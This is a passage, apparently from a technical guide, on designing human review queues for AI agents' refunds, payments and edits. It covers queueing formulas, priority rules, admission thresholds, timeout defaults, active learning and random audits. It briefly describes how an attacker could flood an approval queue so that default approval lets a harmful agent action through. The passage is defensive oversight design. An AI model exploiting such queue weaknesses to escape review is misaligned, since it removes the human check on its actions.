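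Small changes in an escalation threshold can have the same effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends converting escalation rates into the expected number of cases for people before relying on them. At 1,000 actions an hour, increasing the escalation rate from 1.6% to 1.9% increases the wait for this reviewer from 12 minutes to 57.

Sharing a queue shortens waits considerably. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposal for building oversight rules into agent software, uses the standard formula for *c* reviewers who take cases from one queue:

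average wait = chance that all reviewers are busy / (*c* × service rate − arrival rate)

Suppose 72 refunds arrive each hour and four reviewers can each handle 20 an hour. If each reviewer has a separate queue with 18 arrivals an hour, the average wait is 27 minutes. With one shared queue it is about 6 minutes, because nobody sits idle while a colleague has a backlog. A fifth reviewer would cut the shared queue's average wait to less than a minute.

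The company's plan for the day has a utilisation of 100%, at which the formula gives no finite wait. The company can still use every minute of reviewing time if some of the work is not urgent. Payments need only half of that time. If they arrive evenly over the five hours of reviewing and always go first, they wait about a minute on average, plus the time a reviewer needs to finish the current refund. Reviewers can audit refunds between payments, although an audit recovers less than a gate would have saved.

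### Which review goes first

When each case's delay cost per minute is constant, the *cμ rule* gives the best order. It ranks cases by *c*, the cost of a minute's delay, times *μ*, the service rate, which is the same as dividing delay cost per minute by review time. Suppose one review takes 2 minutes and its delay costs $2 a minute, while another takes 12 minutes and its delay costs $10 a minute. The short review goes first because its score is 2/2 = 1 and the long one's is 10/12 = 0.83. The long case then waits 2 minutes, at a cost of $20. In the opposite order, the short case would wait 12 minutes, at a cost of $24.

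This ranking resembles the ranking by value per minute, but it uses the harm from delay to determine when a review should happen. The value of the review determines whether it deserves reviewer time at all. A $120 payment review can wait until the afternoon if the payment is not due until Friday.

With constant delay costs, a busy queue can leave low-ranked cases waiting almost indefinitely. Usually, though, the harm from delay grows. A customer who barely notices a ten-minute wait may complain after two hours. The *generalised cμ rule* handles this by using the cost of the next minute:

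priority of kind *k* = *μ*ₖ × *C*ₖ′(*a*ₖ)

*C*ₖ(*t*) is the total cost of delaying a case of kind *k* by time *t*, *C*ₖ′ is the rate at which that cost rises, and *a*ₖ is how long the oldest waiting case of that kind has waited. Suppose delaying a payment costs 60 cents a minute however long it has waited, and reviewing it takes 12 minutes. Its priority is always 60/12 = 5. For a refund, the next minute of delay costs 1 cent for every minute it has already waited, and review takes 3 minutes. The refund's priority reaches 15/3 = 5 after 15 minutes, and after that it goes ahead of the payment.

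Operations researchers have long argued that this rule is close to optimal when reviewers are busy nearly all the time. Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024), in *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, found that the classic proofs analysed a slightly different rule, based on a case's total time from arrival to decision, which is unknown until the review is over. They proved the result for the usable version, which needs only the wait so far.

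### When urgency is only a prediction

The rules above assume that the company knows which cases are urgent, but it more often has only a classifier's estimate. Lee and colleagues extended the generalised rule to this situation and called the result the *Pcμ rule*.

Suppose 20 of every 100 escalated cases are urgent. An urgent case takes six minutes to review, and its next minute of delay costs 10 cents for every minute it has already waited. An ordinary case takes three minutes, and its next minute of delay costs 1 cent for every minute waited. The classifier labels 70% of urgent cases as urgent and 30% as ordinary. It labels 10% of ordinary cases as urgent and 90% as ordinary. These four rates form its *confusion matrix*, a table of how often each true class gets each label.

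The Pcμ rule first uses the matrix to work out what each pile of cases really contains. If *p*ₖ is the share of cases in true class *k* and *q*ₖₗ the share of those that get label *l*, then:

share of pile *l* that is truly *k* = *p*ₖ*q*ₖₗ / sum of *p*ⱼ*q*ⱼₗ over all classes *j*

It then uses these shares as weights to average the delay costs and review times for each pile. A pile's priority is its average delay cost divided by its average review time, and the reviewer takes the oldest case from the pile with the highest priority.

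| Label | Truly urgent | Truly ordinary | Average review | Average rise in delay cost | Priority per minute waited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 14 | 8 | 4.9 minutes | 6.7 cents | 1.37 |
| Ordinary | 6 | 72 | 3.2 minutes | 1.7 cents | 0.52 |

A case labelled ordinary therefore goes first once it has waited 2.6 times as long as the oldest case labelled urgent. A company that assumed the labels were all correct would use 10 cents and 1 cent as the delay costs, and would make a case labelled ordinary wait 6.6 times as long. That would be a mistake, because 6 of the 20 urgent cases are labelled ordinary.

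Lee and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation of content moderation, using real comments on online articles. They sorted comments into ten classes by which of five groups they mentioned and whether they were toxic. The scheduler was given the group but had to rely on a language model's prediction of toxicity. Toxic comments took longer to review, and delaying them was set to do 10 to 25 times as much harm. The study measured how much more harm from delay each scheduler produced than one given every comment's true class. Over 50,000 runs, this excess was about 30% lower under the Pcμ rule than under a scheduler that treated the predicted labels as correct. It was also 60–70% lower than under the best of 672 versions of a scheduler trained by deep reinforcement learning. The gains persisted when conditions differed from those the rules were designed for.

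Accuracy was a poor guide for choosing a classifier. Among 500 variants of the toxicity model, those with similar accuracy differed by up to 15–20% in the harm from delay they caused, and some less accurate models did better. An error that places a slow, urgent case among ordinary ones does more harm than one that moves a harmless comment up the queue.

The simulated delay costs and review times were assumptions. The theory also assumes a reviewer can drop one case for a more urgent one and resume it later without any penalty, which is easier for a computer than for a person in the middle of reviewing a contract. It also requires a reliable confusion matrix. A company that estimates the matrix only from cases that reached reviewers will know little about the errors among the rest.

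### Setting the filter and the staff together

A company can reduce waiting by hiring reviewers or by sending them fewer cases. Lee and colleagues treat these as one decision. A filter lets a case through to reviewers only if its risk score is above a threshold, and the company chooses the threshold with the lowest total of four costs:

total cost = harm from unreviewed cases + reviewers' pay + cost of misclassifying the reviewed cases + cost of delay

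Once the company has chosen a threshold, the number of reviewers follows:

reviewers needed = arrivals an hour × sum over classes of (share of arrivals × share that passes the filter × hours per review)

Suppose 1,000 cases arrive an hour, 5% of them urgent, and reviews take six minutes for urgent cases and three for ordinary ones. A filter that sends reviewers 90% of the urgent cases and 20% of the ordinary ones requires 14 reviewers. A stricter filter that sends them 70% and 10% requires just over eight, but it leaves 15 urgent cases an hour unreviewed instead of five.

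The company finds the best threshold by trying a range of them and estimating the delay cost of each with a short mathematical simulation that does not track individual cases. In numerical experiments by Lee and colleagues, standard measures of prediction quality identified the right threshold when either filtering or hiring costs dominated, but failed when the company had to balance several costs.

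The staffing formula provides just enough reviewers to be busy all the time, so the shared-queue formula is better for deciding how much spare capacity to keep. Lee and colleagues also give each reviewer a separate queue and assign cases at random, which is common in content moderation because it spreads the mental workload fairly. In the earlier example, separate queues raised the average wait from 6 minutes to 27, so a company that wants this fairness may need more staff.

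### Admitting a case only if it is worth the delay

Reordering a queue changes which cases wait, but it doesn't reduce the work. When the company cannot add reviewers at short notice, it has to admit fewer cases to the queue.

Adding one case to the queue can delay many others. In the table of waits, going from 18 to 19 refunds an hour raises the average number waiting from about 8 to about 18, so each extra refund adds about ten hours of waiting across the queue. At 10 cents a minute, that wait costs $60, while reviewing the extra refund is worth $4.20.

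Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, propose an admission rule that takes this into account. When a post arrives, a machine decides whether to keep or remove it, and that decision stands until a reviewer reverses it. The rule sends the post to reviewers if:

*β* × *r* × *ℓ* ≥ *Q*

Relying on the machine has an expected loss of *r* per period. If people will see the post for *ℓ* periods, an immediate review would avoid a loss of *r* × *ℓ*. *Q* is the number of posts of the same type already waiting, and *β* sets how much loss justifies adding one more to the queue. When a reviewer becomes free, they take the next post from the type with the largest product of queue length and service rate.

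The example company could admit a refund if reviewing it is worth at least $2.10 for every refund already waiting. An average refund, worth $4.20, would then join a queue of up to two, and one of the 200 riskiest, worth $16.80, would join a queue of up to eight. When two refunds are waiting, the threshold is $4.20 for a three-minute review, or $1.40 a minute, which is the price of a reviewer minute in the daily plan. Here, though, the price rises and falls with the length of the queue. The mathematics is also the same, since Lykouris and Weng's proof uses queue lengths as Lagrange multipliers.

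*Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models congestion with a cost that can rise faster and faster as the queue lengthens, because long delays break service agreements and drive customers away. A company facing those losses should set the cost of each waiting refund above $2.10 when the queue is long.

A fixed threshold can't adjust in this way. If two of the four reviewers go to lunch, it admits too many refunds, and on a quiet afternoon it turns away refunds that idle reviewers could have checked. Lykouris and Weng illustrate the problem with an example in which one post arrives in every period and the only reviewer needs two periods on average to check one. A perfect plan reviews half of the posts as soon as they arrive and leaves half of the avoidable loss, while reviewing nothing leaves all of it. Admitting every post still leaves at least two thirds of the loss over a long run, because the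 queue keeps growing and the reviewer reaches most posts after they have done their harm. A fixed threshold admits either every post or none whenever all the arriving posts fall on the same side of it.

Their guarantee compares the rule with an ideal plan that knows all arrivals and staffing in advance and reviews every admitted post without delay:

extra loss per period ≤ constant × (*w* × √(*Kℓ*) + *K*)

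Here *K* is the number of types, *ℓ* is now the longest time any post stays in view, and *w* is the length of the window within which the ideal plan may match posts to reviewers' time. With a fixed threshold, the extra loss can grow in proportion to *ℓ*. If posts stayed in view 100 times longer, that loss could grow a hundredfold, while the bound for the congestion-aware rule would grow about tenfold. Lykouris and Weng also proved that for any unchanging, deterministic rule, there is some setting where the extra loss grows at least in proportion to √*ℓ*.

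In a simulation where staffing alternated between nine reviewers and two, the rule's extra loss stayed close to zero. Five policies that ignored the queue did much worse. One of them used the expected arrivals and staffing for every period, so good forecasts did not make up for ignoring the actual backlog.

The model assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. It also fits audits better than approval gates. In content moderation, delay does harm when the machine's provisional decision is wrong. At a gate, the action has no effect until someone approves it, so delay does harm mainly when the action is good. A company can use a similar rule at a gate, but it should base the penalty for each waiting case on the harm done by delaying good actions.

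### How carefully to check when others are waiting

Reviewers can also shorten a queue by reviewing each case faster. When 18 refunds arrive an hour and one person reviews them, cutting the average review from 3 minutes 12 seconds to 3 minutes reduces the average wait from 77 minutes to 27. A little extra care on each case can therefore make refunds wait much longer.

*Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who weighs the expected loss from uncaught errors against how much each minute of review lengthens other people's waits. The best policy is to skip the review when the risk is below a threshold. Above it, the review time should grow with the logarithm of the risk.

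Suppose a refund has a 3% chance of a $200 loss, and every two minutes of checking halves the chance that an error escapes. If delaying the rest of the queue costs 50 cents a minute, the reviewer should spend about four minutes on the refund. At $1 a minute, the reviewer should spend about two minutes, and above about $2.08 a minute, the reviewer should not check it at all. A refund with four times the risk should get about six minutes at $1 a minute.

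A reviewer can also decide as the evidence comes in. Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, studied someone who runs imperfect tests one after another while customers queue. The best strategy is to keep testing as long as the estimated probability stays within a certain range, and to decide once it leaves. The range narrows as the queue grows. With nobody waiting, a reviewer might keep checking any refund with a 5% to 60% chance of being wrong, and with ten waiting, only those between 12% and 30%. (These figures are invented.)

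The reviewer should therefore sometimes decide against the result of a check. A flag from a quick check might raise a refund's chance of error from 3% to 11%, which is still too low to justify blocking it if the threshold for blocking is 1/6 (about 17%). The reviewer might run a second check if the queue is empty, but should approve the refund if the queue is long.

People don't make this adjustment well without help. In the laboratory experiments in *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, participants stopped testing too early when the queue was short and gathering more information would have caused little delay. When the queue was long, they were too slow to decide without a test or to stop waiting for a result. Their accuracy was lower, and their losses from congestion higher, than necessary. Software that suggests a checking time to reviewers based on the queue's length might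 correct both errors, though the experiments did not test that.

### When no reviewer comes in time

Every approval gate needs a rule for actions that are still waiting when time runs out. Besanson compares the average wait with the action's *reversibility window*, the time within which the company can undo it without growing costs. If the average wait is longer, he argues, human oversight of that action does not really exist, even if company policy requires it. The company then has to add reviewers, change what it escalates, ban the action or refuse it by default.

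A company should set its staffing by the share of cases that miss the time limit, because the average wait is too lenient a test. When four reviewers share 72 refunds an hour, the average wait is 6 minutes, but about 21% of refunds wait more than ten. If the limit were ten minutes, those refunds would reach it before anyone had opened the case. A fifth reviewer would cut the share to about 0.4%.

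For the actions that do miss it, the company can block them, allow them, or allow them in a form that it can still reverse. Allowing and blocking have the same expected losses as for any unreviewed action. For the third option:

cost of allowing reversibly = expected harm that a later review would miss + cost of that review

The table uses the example company's figures and a price of $1.40 per reviewer minute. It assumes that blocking a correct action costs $5 for an edit, $10 for a refund and $150 for a payment, and that the company can fully undo any error it catches later.

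| Action | Allow | Block | Allow reversibly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine edit | $0.20 | $4.95 | $2.84 |
| Refund | $6.00 | $9.70 | $6.00 |
| Payment to a new payee | $200.00 | $147.00 | $96.80 |

The company should allow edits outright. Allowing refunds outright costs the same as allowing them reversibly, because reviewing a refund breaks even at a price of $1.40. The company should send payments in a reversible form if one exists and block them otherwise.

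Besanson insists that an escalated action stay blocked until a person approves it. In his main example, an agent's purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a manager, and the system refuses it if none responds. If such orders went through by default, he argues, escalation would stop working when the queue was full, which would defeat the European Union's legal requirement for effective human oversight of high-risk AI. Default approval would also let an attacker who could flood the queue with harmless requests get a harmful one approved just by waiting.

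Even without an attacker, average error rates can understate the danger. Actions run out of time mostly during rushes, and a faulty agent may have caused the rush. If a fault raised the error rate for refunds from 3% to 10%, allowing a refund would cost $20 on average and blocking it would cost $9. The company should therefore switch to blocking refunds that run out of time when the queue grows suddenly for no known reason. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tracking the age of the approval queue, which would reveal such a rush early.

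Blocking every action would mostly stop correct ones. With a 2% error rate, refusing 50 payments stops 49 good ones to prevent one bad one. That is worth doing when each error costs $10,000, but it makes no sense for edits.

Letting an action proceed in a reversible form, for example by scheduling a payment for the next morning, avoids much of this harm. Someone still has to review the action, so this option moves work to a quieter hour but doesn't reduce it. The action also has to stay reversible until a reviewer reaches it. If a bank can recall a payment for only two hours, and that period ends at six in the evening, a reviewer who starts at nine the next morning can no longer stop it.

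## Keeping some reviews for learning and random audit

Under the example company's best plan, reviewers check every payment to a new payee and the 200 refunds with the highest risk scores. They check none of the other 1,750 refunds or the 8,000 routine edits. If the scores are right, this is the best use of the day's review time, but the plan produces almost no evidence about whether they are.

### Why the scores cannot correct themselves

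The *selective labels problem* arises when past decisions determine which outcomes people can see. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases them. The known outcomes therefore don't represent all defendants. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that this makes a new decision system hard to evaluate, because the data come from the system it is meant to improve on.

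In a review queue, the problem affects only actions that are scored too low, because nobody reviews them. When an action is scored too high, reviewers check it and find nothing wrong, and the company can lower the score for similar actions. The gift-card refunds described earlier, for example, stay unreviewed because the scorer rates them at a third of their true expected harm. Retraining the scorer only on reviewed refunds would not correct that rating, because the training data would include no gift-card refunds. Complaints reveal some of these errors, but customers are much more likely to report a refund that is too small than one that is too large.

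Statistical adjustment can help only under certain conditions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that a precise estimate is possible if the recorded data explain which cases people selected and if every kind of case had some chance of selection. When a decision-maker also uses unrecorded information, such as a judge's impression of a defendant, the data may support only a range of values. The company's plan fails the second condition because its gift-card refunds have no chance of selection. No formula can recover their error rate, so the company has to start reviewing some of them.

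### Choosing the cases that teach the most

*Active learning* means choosing which cases people label so that each label improves a model as much as possible. The simplest method is *uncertainty sampling*, which Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, set out as a loop:

1. Train a classifier on a few labelled examples.
2. Apply it to every unlabelled example.
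3. Have a person label the examples whose probability is closest to 50%.
4. Retrain the classifier on all the labels and go back to step 2.

Random labelling works badly when the cases of interest are rare. If one text in 1,000 belongs to a category, a random sample of 500 texts will contain none about 61% of the time. Lewis and Gale tested uncertainty sampling on 319,463 news headlines and ten rare topics, starting with three examples of each topic and labelling four more headlines in each of 249 rounds. In the best case, it needed 1/500 as many labels as random sampling to train an equally good classifier. Wrong agent actions are also rare, so uncertainty sampling could reduce the number of labels a company needs to train a classifier to find them.

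Another method, *query by committee*, uses disagreement between models to choose which cases a person labels. In its original form, it draws two classifiers at random from all those that fit the labels so far, and sends a case to a person only if the two disagree. Under ideal conditions, the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases examined. But Lewis and Gale note that these conditions, which include error-free labels and the possibility of a perfect classifier, rarely hold in real tasks.

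Roy and McCallum (2001), in *Toward Optimal Active Learning through Sampling Estimation of Error Reduction*, object that both methods can waste labels on oddities. A strange case may leave the model very unsure, or split the committee, and still reveal nothing about the ordinary cases that make up most of the work. Their alternative, *expected error reduction*, estimates what each label would do for all the other cases:

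1. Take one unlabelled case and suppose that a person gives it a particular label.
2. Retrain the model with that label and estimate how many of the other cases it would now get wrong.
3. Repeat this for every label the person might give, and average the results, weighting each by how probable the current model considers that label.
4. Do the same for every candidate case, and ask about the one with the lowest expected error.

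On one of two document-sorting tasks, the method reached 85% of full performance with a quarter of the labels that a refined version of query by committee needed. The method requires far more computation because it retrains the model for every possible answer to every possible question, although shortcuts reduce the work.

The three methods can disagree about the same small set of actions. In this invented example, two models each estimate the chance that an action is wrong, and the company weights them equally. A wrong refund costs $20 and a wrong payment $10,000.

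| Action | Model A | Model B | Average | Similar actions waiting | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund for damage, no photo | 50% | 50% | 50% | 30 | $10 |
| Refund in a foreign currency | 10% | 80% | 45% | 10 | $9 |
| Refund to a gift card | 10% | 70% | 40% | 200 | $8 |
| Payment to a new payee | 2% | 2% | 2% | 50 | $200 |

Uncertainty sampling picks the damage refund, whose average is 50%. Reviewing it would settle that refund but would not change the estimate for the other 30, because the models already agree about such cases. Query by committee picks the foreign-currency refund, where the models are 70 points apart.

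Under expected error reduction, the company would review the gift-card refund. Without that review, it would allow all such refunds and expect to misjudge 40% of them, or 80 of the 200 still waiting. If the reviewed refund proves wrong, model B becomes more credible, and the estimated share of the others that are wrong rises to 62.5%. The company would then refuse them and expect to misjudge 37.5%. If the refund proves right, the estimate falls to 25%, and the company would still allow the others. Averaged over both outcomes, it would expect to misjudge 30% of them, or 60 instead of 80. Reviewing the foreign-currency refund would reduce the expected error rate more, from 45% to 25%, but for only ten other refunds, so it would prevent an expected two mistakes.

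The payment has by far the highest expected harm, but reviewing it would teach the company almost nothing, because both models already agree. Reviewing the gift-card refund would teach it the most, although that refund has the lowest expected harm of the four. The refund may also be the better use of a reviewer. If each misjudged refund costs $20, preventing 20 of them is worth $400, compared with at most $200 for reviewing the payment. That advantage shrinks quickly as the company learns which model to trust, and it exists only if the company uses what it learns from the review to decide the other 200 refunds.

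Researchers have recently applied these methods to agents and language models. In *TRACE*, Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) injected faults, such as an object that moves unexpectedly, into records of simulated household tasks. People then checked that each fault was labelled correctly, and a selection rule put the most uncertain records first. Developers also use active learning when they train language models. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) describes systems that choose which pairs of answers people should compare. Its own method selects which problems need a label during reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

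*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable gain from active learning over random sampling. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments, and tested four rules for selecting training comments, two based on uncertainty and two on variety. A language model had already reduced 277,902 comments to the 25,974 about immigration, which may have removed most of the easy, uninformative cases that the rules would otherwise have avoided. If a company's classifier has already settled the clear actions, selecting randomly from the rest could work just as well as active learning.

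Hakimi and colleagues also had a language model label the whole filtered set for $28, while human labels for 3,800 comments cost $316. Classifiers trained on the model's labels did better than those trained on the human labels. The researchers still needed people to label the 1,200 comments used for tuning and testing. The example company could also use a model to label training data and save its reviewers for testing, though a model that misses the same errors as the agents would teach the scorer to miss them too.

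According to *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), selection rules can do no better than random sampling, or can do worse, when the model starts with few labels, when it picks many cases at once, or when the data have changed. All three could apply on the day a company switches its agents to a new model. The paper recommends comparing a rule with several random samples rather than one, because published results for random sampling differ by up to 13% between studies with the same data and settings.

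Actions chosen for their uncertainty also can't be used to estimate an overall error rate, because they are unusual by design. They can even skew what the model learns. The tutorial slides *active learning* give an example in which a classifier is repeatedly trained on labels for the cases nearest its decision boundary. Its error rate settles at 5% however many labels it gets, although 2.5% is achievable, because it never gets labels for the distant cases that would show the boundary is in the wrong place.

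### A queue for learning which default is right

Lykouris and Weng's admission rule sends a post to reviewers when the avoidable loss justifies a longer queue. The rule has the same weakness when nobody knows the losses in advance. Lykouris and Weng show that a common remedy can fail completely. It assumes the highest plausible loss for any type of post with little data, so that unfamiliar posts get reviewed.

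In one example, a platform receives texts and videos. Half of the texts and 95% of the videos are harmful. A video stays in view for only 1/96 as long as a text, so a wrong decision about a text does much more damage. Reviewers always serve the longer queue, which is always the queue of texts, so they almost certainly never see a video. With no data on videos, the machine keeps all of them, including the harmful 95%. It would have learned to remove videos by default if reviewers had checked a few.

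Their solution is a separate *label-driven queue*. For each type of post, the system calculates a range of plausible values for the average harm, which is positive if posts of that type should be removed and negative if they should stay. The range narrows as labels accumulate. If it still extends beyond a small margin on both sides of zero, the right default is still unclear, and the next post of that type enters the label-driven queue. The queue holds at most one post at a time, and reviewers always take that post first.

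Suppose the example company's agents start issuing store credit. After a few reviews, the average effect of a credit could be anywhere from a $3 gain to a $5 loss. The company has set a margin of $1, so the next credit goes to the label-driven queue. Once the range narrows to a loss of between 50 cents and $4, blocking credits is the better default, and new credits no longer go to that queue.

These reviews use little time in the long run. Lykouris and Weng prove that the number of posts entering the queue grows at most with the logarithm of the running time. They prefer this to setting aside a fixed share of reviewers for labelling, which can waste reviewers' time when posts and staffing fluctuate. But they assume that the average harm of each type never changes. An agent's error rate can jump after an update, and by then the label-driven queue may no longer include that kind of action.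 The queue also helps decide only whether to allow or block by default, and doesn't measure how much the company is losing on the actions it allows.

### Random audits

A *random audit* reviews actions picked by chance with known probabilities. The probabilities don't have to be equal. If an action had a 2% chance of selection, it stands for 50 similar actions, so the company divides whatever it finds by the probability:

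estimated total loss = sum over reviewed actions of (loss found / probability of selection)

Statisticians call this *inverse-probability weighting*, and it works for counts of errors as well as for losses. Suppose that over ten days, reviewers check all 2,000 of the highest-scoring refunds and find 240 errors. They also check 350 of the other 17,500, picked at random, and find 7. Assume they catch every error in the refunds they check. Each of the 240 errors counts once, because those refunds were certain to be reviewed. Each of the 7 counts 50 times, because the other refunds each had a 1 in 50 chance of review. The estimate is 240 + (7 × 50) = 590 wrong refunds out of 19,500, or 3.0%.

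Without the weights, the company would divide 247 errors by 2,350 reviews and overestimate the error rate at 10.5%, more than three times the weighted figure. The weighted figure is uncertain because it depends heavily on only seven errors. Its 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 5%, and the company would need more days of auditing to narrow it.

When payment amounts vary widely, auditing each payment with a probability proportional to its amount gives steadier estimates of the total loss. Suppose the company audits a $1,000 payment with a probability of 1%, a $10,000 payment with 10% and a $50,000 payment with 50%. Each audited payment that turns out to be a total loss then adds $100,000 to the estimate, because the loss is divided by the probability of the audit ($1,000 / 0.01 = $50,000 / 0.5 = $100,000). If every payment had a 5% chance instead, a lost $50,000 payment would add $1 million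 if it was audited and nothing otherwise.

Tax authorities have to both find errors and measure them. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and separately audits suspicious returns to collect it. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether one set of audits could do both. The method groups returns by predicted underpayment, picks groups at random while favouring the riskier ones, and then picks a return at random within each chosen group. Every return has a known chance of selection, so the weighting formula applies.

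The study simulated annual audits using IRS records from 2006 to 2014, choosing 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. Bias is the average error in the estimate of mean underpayment, and spread is the standard deviation of that estimate across runs.

| How the audits were chosen | Tax recovered | Bias | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
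| The same, with about 10% picked at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| At random, favouring riskier returns | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Entirely at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

The differences in tax recovered between the first three rows are within the margin of error, so Henderson and colleagues removed nearly all of the bias while losing little or no revenue. However, their estimate was much less stable. With a spread of 31%, a single run's estimate could easily be further from the truth than the biased one. A company that audits every day can reduce the spread by averaging over many days, but averaging doesn't reduce bias. All the methods began with two years of purely random audits, so a company that has never sampled at random could expect a bias larger than 16%.

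The example company could start with routine edits, which nobody reviews under the best plan. With 120 minutes a day, reviewers can check 60 randomly chosen edits, or 300 in five days. Suppose they find no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of that result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. (A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of clean reviews.) If reviewers detect only 80% of errors, the bound rises to about 1.25%. The company needs to measure the detection rate separately, for example by planting known errors among the edits.

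The audit costs $168 a day, because the same 120 minutes could be spent reviewing 40 randomly chosen refunds, and each of those reviews is worth $4.20. Confirming that edits don't need regular review would cost much less. At $1.40 per reviewer minute, reviewing edits would be worthwhile only if at least 17.5% of them were wrong, and 20 reviews that find no errors are enough to rule that out.

The stronger reason to keep auditing is that agents change. Suppose an update raises the error rate for edits from 1% to 5%. The company then loses an extra $6,400 a day, and reviewers find two or three errors a day instead of one every two days. Twenty working days of auditing cost $3,360, so the audit pays for itself if it reveals one such fault a month a day earlier than complaints would have.

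A clean sample puts a likely upper limit on the error rate, but not on the size of the errors. If one edit in 10,000 caused a $20,000 loss, edits would do about ten times as much harm as the company believes, and a sample of 300 would have a 3% chance of including one of those edits. This is a further reason to have a separate review for edits that could do the most damage, such as price-list changes.

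### Dividing audits between kinds of action

Sixty edits a day may not be the best sample if the company wants to know its total loss from unreviewed actions. The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out in 1934 how to divide a sample between groups. With costs included, his rule is:

number of audits of kind *q* is proportional to √(*w*_q × *A*_q / *c*_q)

*A*_q is the variance of audit results for that kind of action, *c*_q is the time one audit takes, and *w*_q is how much an accurate estimate for that kind matters. When the goal is to estimate the total loss across all actions, *w*_q is the square of the number of actions of that kind. Kinds of action therefore get more audits if they are numerous, vary more in their audit results or are quick to check.

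The unreviewed actions are 8,000 edits and 1,750 refunds, about 2% of which are wrong. Losses vary more among refunds (standard deviation $28) than among edits (about $2). Under Neyman's rule, a 120-minute audit would cover about 32 refunds and 12 edits. Splitting the time equally between refunds and edits would take about a third longer to reach the same precision, and auditing only edits would leave most of the loss unmeasured.

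The rule needs the variances, which the company doesn't know before it starts auditing. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, designed a policy that learns them along the way. It begins with three human labels for each kind of task. Each further label goes to the kind with the highest value of:

*w*_q × (estimated *A*_q + an allowance for uncertainty) / (*c*_q × *n*_q²)

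Here *n*_q is the number of labels so far. Suppose two kinds have ten labels each and the same importance and cost, but variances of 4 and 1. Ignoring the allowance, their scores are 0.04 and 0.01, so the next label goes to the more variable kind. The allowance is largest for kinds with few labels, which stops the policy from neglecting a kind that looked easy by chance.

The policy also uses AI predictions to make estimates from human labels more precise. Suppose people find that 3% of the edits in a sample are wrong. An AI checker flags 6% of the sample but only 4% of all edits, which suggests the sample contained more bad edits than usual. With a correction weight of 0.5, the estimated error rate for all edits becomes 3% + 0.5 × (4% − 6%) = 2%. *A*_q is then the variance that remains after this correction, so people label fewer cases of the kinds the AI already judges well.

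In simulations with 100 tasks, the policy needed 17.9% to 22.7% fewer human labels than an even split to reach the same accuracy. On real data from a survey with 68 questions and over 2,000 respondents, it saved at most 4.5%. The savings were smaller mainly because the survey questions were more alike, so an even split was only about 10% worse than the ideal allocation. In the simulation, where Ye and colleagues had made the tasks differ widely, an even split was 36.4% worse.

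The policy also learned slowly from yes-or-no questions. If the first few answers agreed, the estimated variance was too low, and the question got too few further labels. Below about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, the even split was more accurate. The problem would be worse for agent errors, because they are rare yes-or-no outcomes. With a 1% error rate, the first three audits of edits will find no errors 97% of the time, and the estimated variance will be zero. The company should start from past error rates rather than from three audits.

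The company could still gain more than the survey suggests, because its kinds of action differ so much in stakes and review time. When Ye and colleagues gave the survey questions different weights, costs and variances all at once, the policy's error was up to 40% lower than with an even split. But the company already knows most of those differences and can get much of the benefit by using Neyman's rule with rough estimates.

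### When the other side can respond

Random selection also helps when people affected by a review can learn the rule and adapt to it. Suppose the company reviews every refund above $100 and none below. A dishonest customer who works this out will claim $90 for an item that never came back, without risking a review. The company's records will then show that large refunds are becoming safer.

Economists have studied this problem since Robert Townsend's 1979 model of costly verification, in which one party sees how much a project earned and the other can pay to check. If checks must follow a fixed rule, the best contract demands a fixed payment and checks only when the first party reports earning too little to pay it, much as a lender investigates a borrower who defaults. This rule is predictable, but it works because every lie that would save money triggers a check. The $100 rule fails because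 a customer can lie profitably without triggering a check.

Checking every suspicious report is expensive, though, and often unnecessary. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 that random audits generally do better, since a good enough chance of getting caught keeps people honest at lower cost. If cheating gains *G*, getting caught costs *F*, and reviewers detect a share *d* of the cases they see, cheating does not pay when:

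share reviewed ≥ *G* / (*d* × (*G* + *F*))

Suppose a false claim gains a customer $90, a customer who is caught loses an account worth $810 to them, and reviewers detect 70% of the false claims they check. Reviewing one small refund in seven is then enough to make cheating unprofitable. Each review takes $4.20 of reviewer time, so this costs an average of 60 cents per small refund, compared with $4.20 if every one is reviewed. The selection has to be unpredictable. If the company reviewed the same share by checking every refund requested before ten in the morning, customers could avoid review by making false claims later in the day.

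Game theorists call this an *inspection game*. If nobody cheats, the company can save money by cancelling the reviews, but then cheating becomes profitable again, so neither side can settle on a fixed choice. In equilibrium, the company reviews just often enough for cheating to break even, and customers cheat just often enough for the reviews to be worth their cost. The company does better if it can commit to reviewing slightly more often, because cheating then stops. Its reviewers will then find almost nothing, so a manager who judges reviews by the errors they catch may cut the reviews.

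Random review does not deter someone with little to lose. For an attacker who uses throwaway accounts, *F* is close to zero, so the required review rate in the formula exceeds 100%. The company would do better to limit what a new account can claim. Random review is also a poor substitute for full review when a single mistake is very expensive. Reviewing one in seven payments to new payees might discourage dishonest suppliers, but it would miss most of the agents' honest errors, which cost $10,000 each.

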